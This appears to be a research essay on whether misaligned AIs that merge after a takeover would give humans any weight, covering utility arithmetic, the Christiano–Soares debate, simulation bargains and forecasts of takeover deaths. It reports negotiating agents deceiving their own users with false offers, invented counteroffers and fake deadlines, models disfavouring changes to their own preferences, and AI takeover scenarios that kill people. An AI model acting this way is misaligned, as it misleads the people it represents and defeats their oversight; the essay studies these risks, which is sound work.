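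*Agentic Inequality* (2025) examines the gaps in power and outcomes that could result if people differ in their access to AI agents or in the quality and number of their agents. One possible remedy, which *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) attributes to supporters of agent-run markets, is to provide everyone with a basic agent. Another is to certify agents, so that a person's agent deals only with agents of similar ability. Both depend on someone who can set rules for the market. In a merger nobody could do that, and the aligned AI would have to deal with whatever AIs existed.

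The experiments also test only part of what would matter in a merger. The agents bargained over prices, and none could seize the goods if talks failed. In the example of A and B, any split that gave A between 48 and 68 units was better than war. Bargaining skill would affect where in that range they settled, but the range itself comes from military strength, which no experiment tested.

Strong agents can still be unfaithful to their users. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In some, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult the user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

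Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain disappeared when the user replied only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user gave real answers only at the start. This suggests that people gain by staying involved, even if their agent already has good instructions.

But in 14.3 per cent of the games, the agent misled or pressured its own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Others claimed to have sent counteroffers that they hadn't sent, or invented deadlines to hurry the user into agreeing. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the agents earned, so a user couldn't have detected it from the results. Pan and colleagues used recent models but not the most capable ones, and an AI able to negotiate a merger might be far more reliable. The people it represented would still have to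 rely mostly on what it told them when deciding whether to approve the merger.

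## Human weight that comes from slight concern or from distant trading partners

Even if no party to a merger serves people, one of the AIs might happen to care about them a little. Suppose ten equally strong AIs merge, and each gets a weight of 0.1. Nine care only about products such as staples. The tenth gives 99 per cent of its concern to thumbtacks and 1 per cent to human welfare. The successor multiplies everything in the tenth AI's utility function by 0.1, so its weight on human welfare is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. In general, the human weight is

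*h* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*k*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*k*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*k*<sub>n</sub>,

where each *w* is one AI's weight and each *k* is that AI's degree of concern for people.

If the weights add up to 1, *h* is an average of the AIs' degrees of concern, with stronger AIs counting for more. It can't exceed the concern of the AI that cares most. If all ten AIs had 1 per cent concern, the successor would also have 1 per cent. But the concerns add up only if they are for the same thing, as in the earlier example of ten AIs that shared a concern for human welfare.

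On average, a merger dilutes slight concern for humans no more than a war would. Suppose one of ten AIs gives humans 1 per cent weight and the others give them none. An equal merger would guarantee humans 0.1 per cent weight. If the AIs instead fought until one was left, each with the same chance of winning, humans would have a 10 per cent chance of getting 1 per cent weight, which also averages 0.1 per cent.

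An AI that objects to human presence lowers the total weight on humans. Suppose one of the other nine wants planets left in their natural state and puts a weight of −2 per cent on people living on them. The total is then 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.02 = −0.001, and the successor would give up a little of what it otherwise values to be rid of people. The two AIs' goals aren't exact opposites, though, so the successor could satisfy both by housing people in artificial habitats.

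People need a positive weight in the merged utility function even if none of the merging AIs is hostile to them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would destroy people as a side effect of using the Earth and the sun for other purposes. He compares people to horses, which survived the loss of their economic usefulness because some humans like having them around.

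Competition could gradually eliminate AIs' slight concern for humans before any merger took place. In a later forum discussion, one commenter reasoned that AIs that devote no resources to people will gain resources slightly faster, so slight concern is likely to disappear after many generations of AIs. A patient AI could avoid this by competing as hard as the others and postponing its kindness until it had a secure agreement, such as a merger. An early merger might therefore be better than a late one for people who depend on slight concern.

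### The dispute between Christiano and Soares

Christiano and Soares argued in forum comments about whether a misaligned AI would have even slight concern for humans. Christiano called this concern kindness, which he defined as caring about what existing weak agents want, and he measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping them. He estimated that humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources this way, although they also kill many animals for other purposes. As he read them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

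Christiano found that confidence hard to justify. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, have at least a million times more kindness than that, and nobody designed them to be kind. He thought a messy set of preferences made some kindness more likely. For example, if an AI had a trillion independent drives of equal strength, and each had a one in a trillion chance of being kind, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was. He also thought competition would barely select against using so few resources on kindness, so whether an AI is kind would depend on what training happens to produce.

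Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a list of accidents. Humans had to trade favours, weren't intelligent enough to track favours and kinship exactly, and understood others by empathy. Evolution also stopped shaping them soon after they became intelligent. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes kindness look less unusual, because other minds will have their own lists. For example, developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are sometimes kind, and reward them for seeming kind. He conceded that developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent, and that this training would eventually remove kindness if it were a serious disadvantage.

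Soares mostly disputed what form the kindness would take. He accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today might well have an enjoyable future. But an AI could "satisfy preferences" in many other ways. It might grant every wish, so that only people who wished very carefully survived. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

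He also doubted that humans have the kind of concern Christiano was describing. If humans met a young alien species, he thought, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires. They might not devote even a tiny share of their resources to the aliens' own wishes if there were another use they liked slightly better.

Christiano answered that ordinary people try something else when they find their help is unwelcome. He imagined the weaker alien species debating whether the arriving humans would kill them all. One alien hopes the humans care just enough to leave them a trillionth of the universe, and another insists that whatever the humans did for them would be as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second was mistaken, because respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives. Another participant similarly said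 that anyone worried about harming the aliens could just leave them alone.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different doubt, that an AI that thought hard about its kindness might see no reason to favour existing people over others it could create. If it liked something human-like, it might prefer an idealised version that present people wouldn't recognise as human. Christiano didn't believe that humans, on reflection, would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures, but this was a prediction about humans that neither of them could test.

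By the end, Soares had moved a little and gave at least a one in a thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and change them into something it preferred. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, and had never claimed that people would be safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their side in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with some human-like values is not the same as an AI with all human values at a low weight. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same best day forever. They also expect an AI's small preferences to interact with its larger ones. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to conserve people might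 likewise want to change them. Their examples of concern gone wrong include an AI that counts all animals nearly equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

This matters for the merger formula because *k* is a single number. A larger *k* is better for people if the AI's concern is for something close to what they want, but if the concern is for a distorted version, a larger *k* gives the successor more reason to produce the distortion. In *AI 2027*, a drive of this kind leads to the creation of the office creatures that approve of everything. Christiano's reply works if the AI's concern leads it to ask people what they want and accept the answer. It's much less reassuring if the AI learned from training to seek signs of human approval.

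### What present models prefer

Some evidence comes from the choices of current language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. The outcomes included the model receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model might favour whichever came first, and calculated how often it chose each outcome.

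They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. They gave each outcome a bell curve, whose mean represents its typical utility and whose spread represents how much the model's judgment varied. The further apart two means are relative to the spreads, the more consistently the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean. They tested the fitted curves on choices left out of the fitting.

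The curves predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The value larger models gave a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

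To compare how much a model valued different lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of them and fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

for each group, where *N* is the number of lives and *a* and *b* are constants for that group. Setting two such curves equal gives an exchange rate. If both groups have the same *a*, the rate is the same at every scale, and otherwise it depends on how many lives are at stake.

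GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

These models seem to put a positive value on human lives, and nothing in the results resembles an AI that cares only about paperclips. But the exchange rates compare lives with other lives or with the wellbeing of AIs. They don't show how many resources a model would give up for people, which is what Christiano's measure requires. The method also relies on a model's stated choices between imaginary outcomes, where the model gives up nothing by choosing. Asking in both orders removes a bias towards the first option, but a model that always answered "A" would then look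 indifferent between all outcomes. Coherent answers are evidence of a stable pattern in what a model says, but weaker evidence of what it would do with real power.

Larger models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train on overlapping data. If the merging AIs had all acquired the same concern for people in this way, averaging their utilities wouldn't dilute it. But they would also share its distortions, such as unequal values for lives in different countries, and no other party to the merger would correct them. The larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences changed a lot.

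Developers may be able to correct such values before a merger. In a case study, the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations the training had not covered.

### Cooperating with agents in other worlds

An AI that cared nothing for people might still give them weight to gain the cooperation of distant agents that do care about them. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* makes the best-known argument for such cooperation. It starts with a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply with C or D without talking to one another. Each C gives the other 19 players $2 apiece, and each D gives its sender $5. If everyone replies D, each gets $5. If everyone replies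 C, each gets $38.

Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by choosing D. But Hofstadter told the players that he had chosen them because they think alike. If a player who chooses C can expect the others to have reasoned the same way, choosing C is better evidence of a good result. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. If choosing C raises the probability that each of the others chose C by *d*, the player expects to gain 38*d* dollars and loses 5, so C is better even with an imperfect link, as long as *d* is more than about 13 percentage points.

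Oesterheld applies the argument to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but can never meet. Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where it lives. It can reduce that suffering further, which is worth 1 unit to it, or create something that agents elsewhere value at 100. Another agent, who cares about art, may face the opposite choice in a world full of art and suffering. If each helps the other's goal when it can do so at little loss to its own, both do better. This reasoning underlies Oesterheld's shared weighted sum, whose weights should give every cooperator the same gain.

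In this kind of cooperation, an agent should help even cooperators who could never help it in return, because its choice is linked with the choices of others who can. But Oesterheld argues that helping someone who doesn't reason this way brings no such benefit. So an AI that followed the argument would give weight to people on Earth if they themselves counted as cooperators, or if enough cooperators elsewhere cared about what happened to them.

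The agents must also judge actions by their consequences and care about what happens in places they can't reach. A paperclip-maximizing AI qualifies only if it values paperclips in other universes. The agents need some idea of one another's values, the ability to promote them, and opportunities to benefit others by more than they give up themselves. Oesterheld thinks agents can get at least weak evidence about those values, for example from how evolution and culture shape them.

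If all the AIs in a merger accepted the argument, they would already be maximising the same sum and would have little left to bargain over. If only some did, their cooperation with distant agents would be one more term in the merged function, and the weights of the AIs that rejected the argument would dilute that term like any other slight concern.

### What distant agents would pay for

Soares's objection to bargains between humans and a paperclip AI also applies to its bargains with distant agents. The AI would spare people on those agents' behalf only if sparing them brought it more paperclips than killing them.

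Soares doubts that anyone would offer enough on humans' behalf. Kind agents elsewhere who wanted flourishing civilisations could create them with the fewest resources in worlds where a friendly AI was already in charge, while paperclips would take the fewest resources to make in a world run by a paperclip AI. He also asks why distant agents, with countless other uses for their resources, would choose humans over giant gold obelisks.

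That objection is strong if the distant agents want as many happy beings as possible, because they don't care where those beings live. It's weaker if they object to the killing of people who already exist. Only the AI that controls the Earth can prevent those deaths, so the distant agents can't get the same result with fewer resources elsewhere.

Soares thinks a paperclip AI might scan human brains before destroying them and keep the scans to sell. If it later met kind aliens, they might pay in paperclips for the scans and give the scanned people a small place to live. He doesn't count this as people bargaining with an AI, because the outcome would depend on the kindness and competence of the aliens.

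### Rewards from humans who succeeded

The distant agents with the clearest reason to trade for human survival are humans in worlds where alignment succeeded. Matolcsi (2024) proposes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The humans running them would watch what a misaligned AI does when it takes over a simulated world.

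If the AI leaves people alone, prevents the creation of dangerous rivals and changes its own code so that it can never harm people on Earth, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, it gets at most a computer to run on. It must also make its commitment before it is clever enough to check whether its world is real.

An AI that takes over the real world can't rule out that it is in such a simulation. Let *s* be the probability that it is. If it spares people, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. For an AI with a linear goal, sparing people is therefore better if 10*s* is more than 1 − *s*, that is, if *s* is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

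Sparing the Earth might use up far more than one planet's worth of resources, because it could delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million of the resources within reach. He thinks the humans who succeeded could promise one part in ten million, which would still make up for the loss. An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish some limited task, could be persuaded with fewer resources. He would guarantee its goal if it handed power to an aligned successor, give it a 50 per cent chance of achieving the goal if it only spared people, and give it at most a 25 per cent chance if it did neither.

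In an earlier comment thread, Soares had given three objections to the idea that humans in successful worlds would give up resources to help humans in the others. First, he suspected that the outcome is already nearly settled, so someone who gives alignment a 20 per cent chance can't infer that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches of a quantum multiverse. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> would succeed, and the survivors could hardly secure one star for the others even by giving up everything they had. Second, he thought the survivors wouldn't know which of many possible goals to spend resources on. Third, he thought they would rather spend the resources on themselves.

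Matolcsi answers that the AI should consider all civilisations similar to ours, including ones that diverged from ours two centuries ago, and that humans can run more simulations if successes are rare. The people running a simulation can see which AI it has produced, so they know what that AI wants. Some people would give up a few planets to save the inhabitants of another Earth, even if others thought this wasteful. He accepts that people who simply want as much good as possible should see the trade as a loss, because it gives up ten planets to save one.

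One commenter argued that nobody today can bind the people who would have to pay, just as a rich adult would ignore his childhood vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money, and that an AI unsure of being paid would still have reason to spare people.

Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, in which AIs that killed everyone did well. If humanity's chance of winning was very small, the AI would need few simulations to cancel the effect of all the human ones. On this view, however many simulations each side runs, the result should be the same as in ordinary bargaining, where a side with a tiny chance of winning gets a tiny share. Matolcsi agreed that an ideal reasoner should care only about the total it could expect to receive. He kept the simulations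 because the first AI to take over might reason less perfectly and be more influenced by the thought that its world could be a test.

Even a successful version would not prevent a violent takeover. A few planets matter little to an AI racing rivals for the whole universe, so Matolcsi expects it might still use weapons of mass destruction to win. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly forecasts many deaths but probably not literal extinction.

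In a merger, an AI that took the simulation argument seriously would want its rivals to agree to leave people alone. If all of them took it seriously, they would share that interest, and none would have to compensate the others. If only one did, it would have to give up some of its own gains in exchange for the agreement, and it would probably do so only if sparing people took few resources. The merging AIs would have to make the commitment themselves or write it into their successor's goal, because a far more intelligent successor might be able to tell that its world was real.

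### Tests by unknown simulators

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tries to extend the argument to the case that Soares thought most likely, in which humans practically never win. An AI might then conclude from logic alone that no successful humans exist to run simulations. The post proposes that an advanced civilisation simulate powerful beings, alter their reasoning so that they believe they have no possible challengers, and reward those who are kind to weaker creatures. An AI that knew about such tests couldn't entirely trust its own proof that nobody was simulating it. The post suggests that this faint doubt might justify spending 0.0000001 per cent of the universe on people.

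One commenter saw no reason for a civilisation that had already solved alignment to run such tests. The post's author replied that any group that fears total defeat in some conflict would have a motive.

Matolcsi's more serious objection was that an AI that distrusts logic itself cannot know who the simulators are or what they want. They could be crystal beings who reward the protection of rocks. The author proposed that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, since there are about 10<sup>22</sup> stars to share among them. Matolcsi answered that if the AI is also unsure what counts as an agent, or whether it should create agents that don't exist yet, there are no longer enough stars for everyone.

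He prefers to start with simulators whose wishes an AI could guess, such as the winners in worlds that split from ours after the release of ChatGPT. These would include misaligned AIs as well as humans, and an AI that tried to please all of them would have to divide its efforts among them.

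## What a small weight would buy

Suppose one of these routes works, and the successor's utility function contains a human term with a weight of one millionth. The rest of the weight goes to AI goals that are linear in resources, such as making paperclips. Every utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, so the paperclip utility is 1 if the successor turns everything within reach into paperclips and 0.5 if it turns half. What people get from this weight depends mostly on the shape of the human utility function.

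### Three human utility functions

If human utility is also linear, people get nothing, just as the thumbtack AI did with linear goals and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A lottery agreed on before the merger could have given people a one in a million chance of everything, but the weight alone gives them no chance.

Now let human utility be the logarithm of the share *x* that people get. The successor maximises 0.000001 ln *x* + 0.999999(1 − *x*). Increasing *x* raises the first term at a rate of 0.000001/*x* and lowers the second at a rate of 0.999999. The maximum is where these rates are equal, which is when *x* is about a millionth. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach from Earth, so people would get about 20,000 of them.

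That calculation breaks the rule that every utility runs from 0 to 1. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which people gain one unit whenever their resources grow by a factor of about 2.7. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the worst outcome has no finite utility. Fitting a logarithm between 0 and 1 requires choosing a floor, a level of resources that counts as 0. If there are 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach, and one star counts as 0 and all of them count as 1, the same weight gets people only about 400 galaxies.

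Finally, suppose people want only a habitable Earth. Their utility is 1 if they have it and 0 if they don't. Keeping the Earth habitable adds a millionth to the weighted sum, but if it also reduces the number of paperclips by a fraction *c*, it subtracts about *c*. The successor spares the Earth if *c* is less than a millionth and uses it for paperclips if *c* is more.

| Human utility | What a weight of one millionth gets people |
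|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing |
| Logarithmic, one unit per 2.7-fold increase | About 20,000 galaxies |
| Logarithmic, from 0 at one star to 1 at everything | About 400 galaxies |
| Yes or no | The Earth, if sparing it costs the other goals less than a millionth |

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

One way to estimate *c* is by how much matter the successor would give up. Ord puts the mass and energy of the reachable universe at around 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms, but 69 per cent of that is dark energy, and 98 per cent of the matter is dark matter or very thin gas, which may be impossible to use. That leaves about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> kilograms. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> kilograms, or one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of that. If spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach a thousandth as much matter, and the Earth's share would still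 be only one part in 10<sup>23</sup>.

People also need sunlight. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would give up 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output. The Sun is also only one of at least 10<sup>21</sup> stars within reach, so even giving up all of its output would be a minute share of the total.

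The larger loss comes from delay. Space is expanding, and each year some galaxies move too far away for anything leaving Earth to reach them. In Ord's account, the reachable region is a sphere whose radius is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is three times 1/16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion, or roughly three galaxies a year. The fraction is nearly the same for slower spacecraft.

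The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, the value lost by delaying the use of the universe's resources, gives a similar figure from a rougher estimate. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so one shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its value per year. The upper limit Matolcsi used in his argument about simulations, one part in a hundred million, is about 100 times higher. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity's plans should depend on the relative loss. The relative loss is also what counts in the calculation for an AI whose linear goal runs from 0 to 1.

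A weight of one trillionth would make up for the loss of the Earth's matter about 10<sup>14</sup> times over, but it would have to be 200 times as large to make up for a year's delay.

| Human weight | Longest delay it covers |
|---|---|
| One millionth | 5,000 years |
| One billionth | 5 years |
| One ten-billionth | 6 months |
| One trillionth | Less than 2 days |

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, thinks keeping people alive in shelters would probably delay the successor by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The successor could build at full speed until it had the factories to make shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then carry on. Preserving the Earth's environment would cause a longer delay, perhaps up to a year, though he still expects it to use less than a billionth of all resources. Storing people only as scans of their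 brains might take about a trillionth.

These options also show a risk in the yes-or-no case. The successor would look for the way to turn a no into a yes that uses the fewest resources. If the human term required only that people survive, they would still get shelters or scans, even with a weight large enough to save the whole Earth.

Yudkowsky compares the request for sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. He expects Arnault to refuse, because a sum being small is no reason to pay it, and because there are far more possible $77 requests than Arnault could afford. In a merged function, though, small claims can't use up the resources this way as long as linear goals hold most of the weight. The successor grants a claim only if its weight exceeds the loss to other goals, so the total loss is less than the combined weight of the granted claims. Yudkowsky's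 main point is still correct, because a successor that gives humans zero weight would refuse their claim however small the loss to other goals.

### Where the cost could be higher

The Earth matters far more at the beginning than its share of matter suggests, because all the factories are here. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, from a podcast interview, Yudkowsky says that an AI could start colonising the universe slightly earlier if it used up the accessible energy on the Earth's surface as it left. Suppose that industry doubles every month, and that sparing the Earth makes the successor's industry a thousand times smaller. The successor would then reach every later stage about ten doublings, or ten months, late. A weight of a millionth would be about 6,000 times what is needed to justify that delay, while a weight of a trillionth would be far too small.

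Industry can also make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone deciding to. Ord puts human power use at about 12 trillion watts and the sunlight reaching the Earth at 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. If industry on the ground doubled its power use every month, after 14 months it would give off as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun. Waste heat equal to 1 per cent of sunlight would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and industry would reach that level in the eighth month. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said he thought by-products like waste heat were a more plausible cause of death than collectors around the Sun. A successor that gave people a small weight would have to act on it within months, and if the AIs merged a year into such a boom, everyone might already be dead.

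Before a merger, an AI that delays can also lose part of its share of the future. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a couple of days could win one side a much larger share of all resources. If a two-day lead would raise an AI's share from 50 to 51 per cent, an AI that slowed down for two days to protect people would lose a hundredth of all resources. That is 50 million times what a successor with no rivals would lose from a year's delay. An early merger would be good for people in this respect, because it would end the race and so reduce what an AI gives up by sparing them. Soares doesn't expect the problem to arise, since he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

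An impatient AI would also lose more from a delay. If it valued future paperclips 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08 per cent of its goal, or 800 times the loss that a weight of a millionth could justify. Greenblatt notes that, as a partial consolation, impatient AIs have less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals from humans.

Soares argues that a superintelligence might also kill people because, having built it, they might build a rival. He thinks it would be easier to take them apart than to watch them all. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-run effects of AI, added that several superintelligent guards for each person would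 not need many resources compared with the people's own upkeep.

Other parties may want the Earth too. Christiano mentions AIs that might care about turning this planet in particular into a datacentre. If the human term has a weight of one millionth and a term for the datacentre has two millionths, people lose the Earth even though sparing it would barely set back the paperclip goal. The successor could still house them elsewhere. Greenblatt points out that giving people a star some decades later would take very little from an AI's other goals compared with the initial delay. But that would only satisfy a human term for having somewhere to live, not one for keeping the Earth.

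### Every scale favours someone

When all utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the effect of a small weight depends on which outcomes are on the list. In the yes-or-no case, the worst outcome for people was losing the Earth. Suppose the list also includes an endless future of torture, which people consider far worse than extinction. Torture now scores 0, extinction 0.99 and survival 1. Saving people from extinction raises their utility by only 0.01, so a weight of one millionth justifies a loss to the AIs of only one part in a hundred million. That is a hundredth of the loss it justified in the yes-or-no case, although people's wishes are the same.

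What a small weight buys also depends on how much of the universe the AI can reach. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. The commenter expected it to slow its expansion to spare them, but it would wait less than an hour, because Ord estimates that every second of delay puts thousands of stars out of reach. On the scale from 0 to 1, its weight on people is below 10<sup>−14</sup>. If it could reach only the Sun, the same preferences would make people by far its highest priority.

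Greenblatt used "slight concern" differently, to describe an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became. He finds this concern natural, and points out that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. His critic replied that ignoring quantities in this way is a human weakness that a superintelligence is unlikely to share.

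Neither kind of concern is more correct, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no basis for choosing between them. A party to the merger could refuse a bad scale, but if people's interests count only because some AI cares slightly about them, no party has a reason to argue for a scale that suits those people.

### When many AIs care a little

People with linear wants get nothing in the basic case because each rival goal has a larger weight than theirs. But if enough AIs with different goals share the same concern, its combined weight can exceed that of each of those goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which only they value, or with something everyone values a thousandth as much, such as happy civilisations. All their preferences are linear. Acting alone, they would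 all choose the simulations. If they agree to spend everything on the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

If the people are instead a million equally strong AIs that merge, each with its own private goal and a concern of a thousandth for human flourishing, then each private goal ends up with a weight of about a millionth and human flourishing with about a thousandth. The successor therefore spends everything on human flourishing. This happens roughly when the number of AIs multiplied by their degree of concern is greater than 1. Ten AIs would need a concern of about a tenth each, as in the earlier example, and AIs with a concern of a millionth would have to number more than a million. Their private goals would also have to differ, because a million copies of one model that all wanted paperclips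 would give paperclips nearly all the weight.

Forethought finds much smaller gains when only two parties trade and each has linear goals the other doesn't share. At best, each would get almost all the value it could from both sides' resources instead of from only its own half, so its total would at most double. That limits what people with linear wants could gain by bargaining with a single paperclip AI.

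Forethought also notes that a party could cheat by changing its own goals so that it no longer valued the shared good, leaving the others to provide it. Basing the merger on each AI's original goals, as a commenter suggested to Ngo, would prevent this if the AIs could reconstruct those goals. Habryka's doubt applies here too, since the shared good might be new civilisations built where the old one stood.

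### Forecasts of whether AIs would spare people

Yudkowsky and Soares think the human weight will almost certainly be zero, or will attach to something that isn't really people. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, in the online companion to their book, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though it says the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny fraction of concern would be enough to spare people. But he thinks a tiny fraction is as hard to produce as full concern, just as running Windows 11 only a small part of the time still requires someone to write all of it.

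Greenblatt is much more hopeful about human survival, but not about much else. In his notes he guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people, with about a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction. He thought there was about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or from trade with others who cared. He attributed 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. He attributed most of the rest to the takeover itself, in which AIs might kill people to improve their chances of winning, and to AIs that actively wanted to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

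He became slightly less optimistic in the discussion that followed. He raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from about 25 to 35 per cent, and left the chance of something like extinction at around 25 per cent. He thought it about 35 per cent likely that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them, which would cover about six months of delay. He thought it about 75 per cent likely that trade with aliens or distant agents would make that spending worthwhile, assuming the AIs took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

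One of his readers accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, nearly all of it from possible trade with aliens. The reader gave a 1 per cent chance that training would leave AIs with a usable concern for people, arguing that if developers had come that close to success, the AIs probably wouldn't have taken over.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about the likely distribution of deaths. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because humans would fight back and would be unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industry unless they lost all their power almost instantly. A similar forecast from the same debate gives a 63 per cent chance that AI kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per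 cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions. The outcomes with less than 1 per cent killed are mostly futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, the same forecast implies that about 89 per cent of people would die.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares thinks most versions of selling people's brain scans to aliens are close enough to death that he doesn't qualify his warnings. Greenblatt counts a forced scan as death only if the person would still object to it after reflection.

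All these numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. They also concern takeovers in general, not mergers. A weight in the successor's utility function could reduce deaths from industrial expansion after the merger, but not deaths from an earlier takeover. In Greenblatt's forecast, the takeover alone kills about a quarter of the people who would otherwise escape extinction from industrial expansion.

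### The Earth without the stars

Even if the successor spared the Earth, people would lose nearly everything else within reach. Soares, replying to Greenblatt, said that at best humanity would end up as something like zoo animals. He cares mostly about making the whole universe wonderful, and has said he hasn't tried hard to work out whether people would end up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or dead, because the difference matters little by comparison.

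In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Warnings that AI will almost certainly kill everyone would therefore mislead them if survival were likely. Soares doubted that people would keep these priorities after reflection. Shulman also thought even a small share could be much better than confinement, since giving people advanced technology and room beyond the solar system would take very little of the AIs' resources.

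The three utility functions value the same outcome differently. For someone who only wants a habitable Earth, a successor that spares it is as good as one that people control. Someone with logarithmic preferences who is left with one star out of 10<sup>22</sup> is 73 doublings short of having them all, and each doubling matters equally. For someone with linear preferences, being left with one star is nearly as bad as extinction.

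Most people probably have some mixture of these wishes. Suppose half of human utility comes from a yes-or-no wish for the Earth and half from a linear wish for the rest of the universe. With a weight of one millionth, the Earth is worth half a millionth to the successor, which is enough to justify more than two thousand years of delay. The linear half gets nothing, so the outcome is worth 0.5 out of 1 to these people. Raising their weight to a thousandth, or even a tenth, wouldn't improve it.

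Survival could also be worse than extinction. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post about sunlight thought being a happy pet was better than being dead. Another was troubled that people who predict AIs will care slightly about humans rarely mention that AIs might keep humans alive in conditions worse than death. A yes-or-no term that covers only whether people are alive gives the successor no reason to avoid such conditions.
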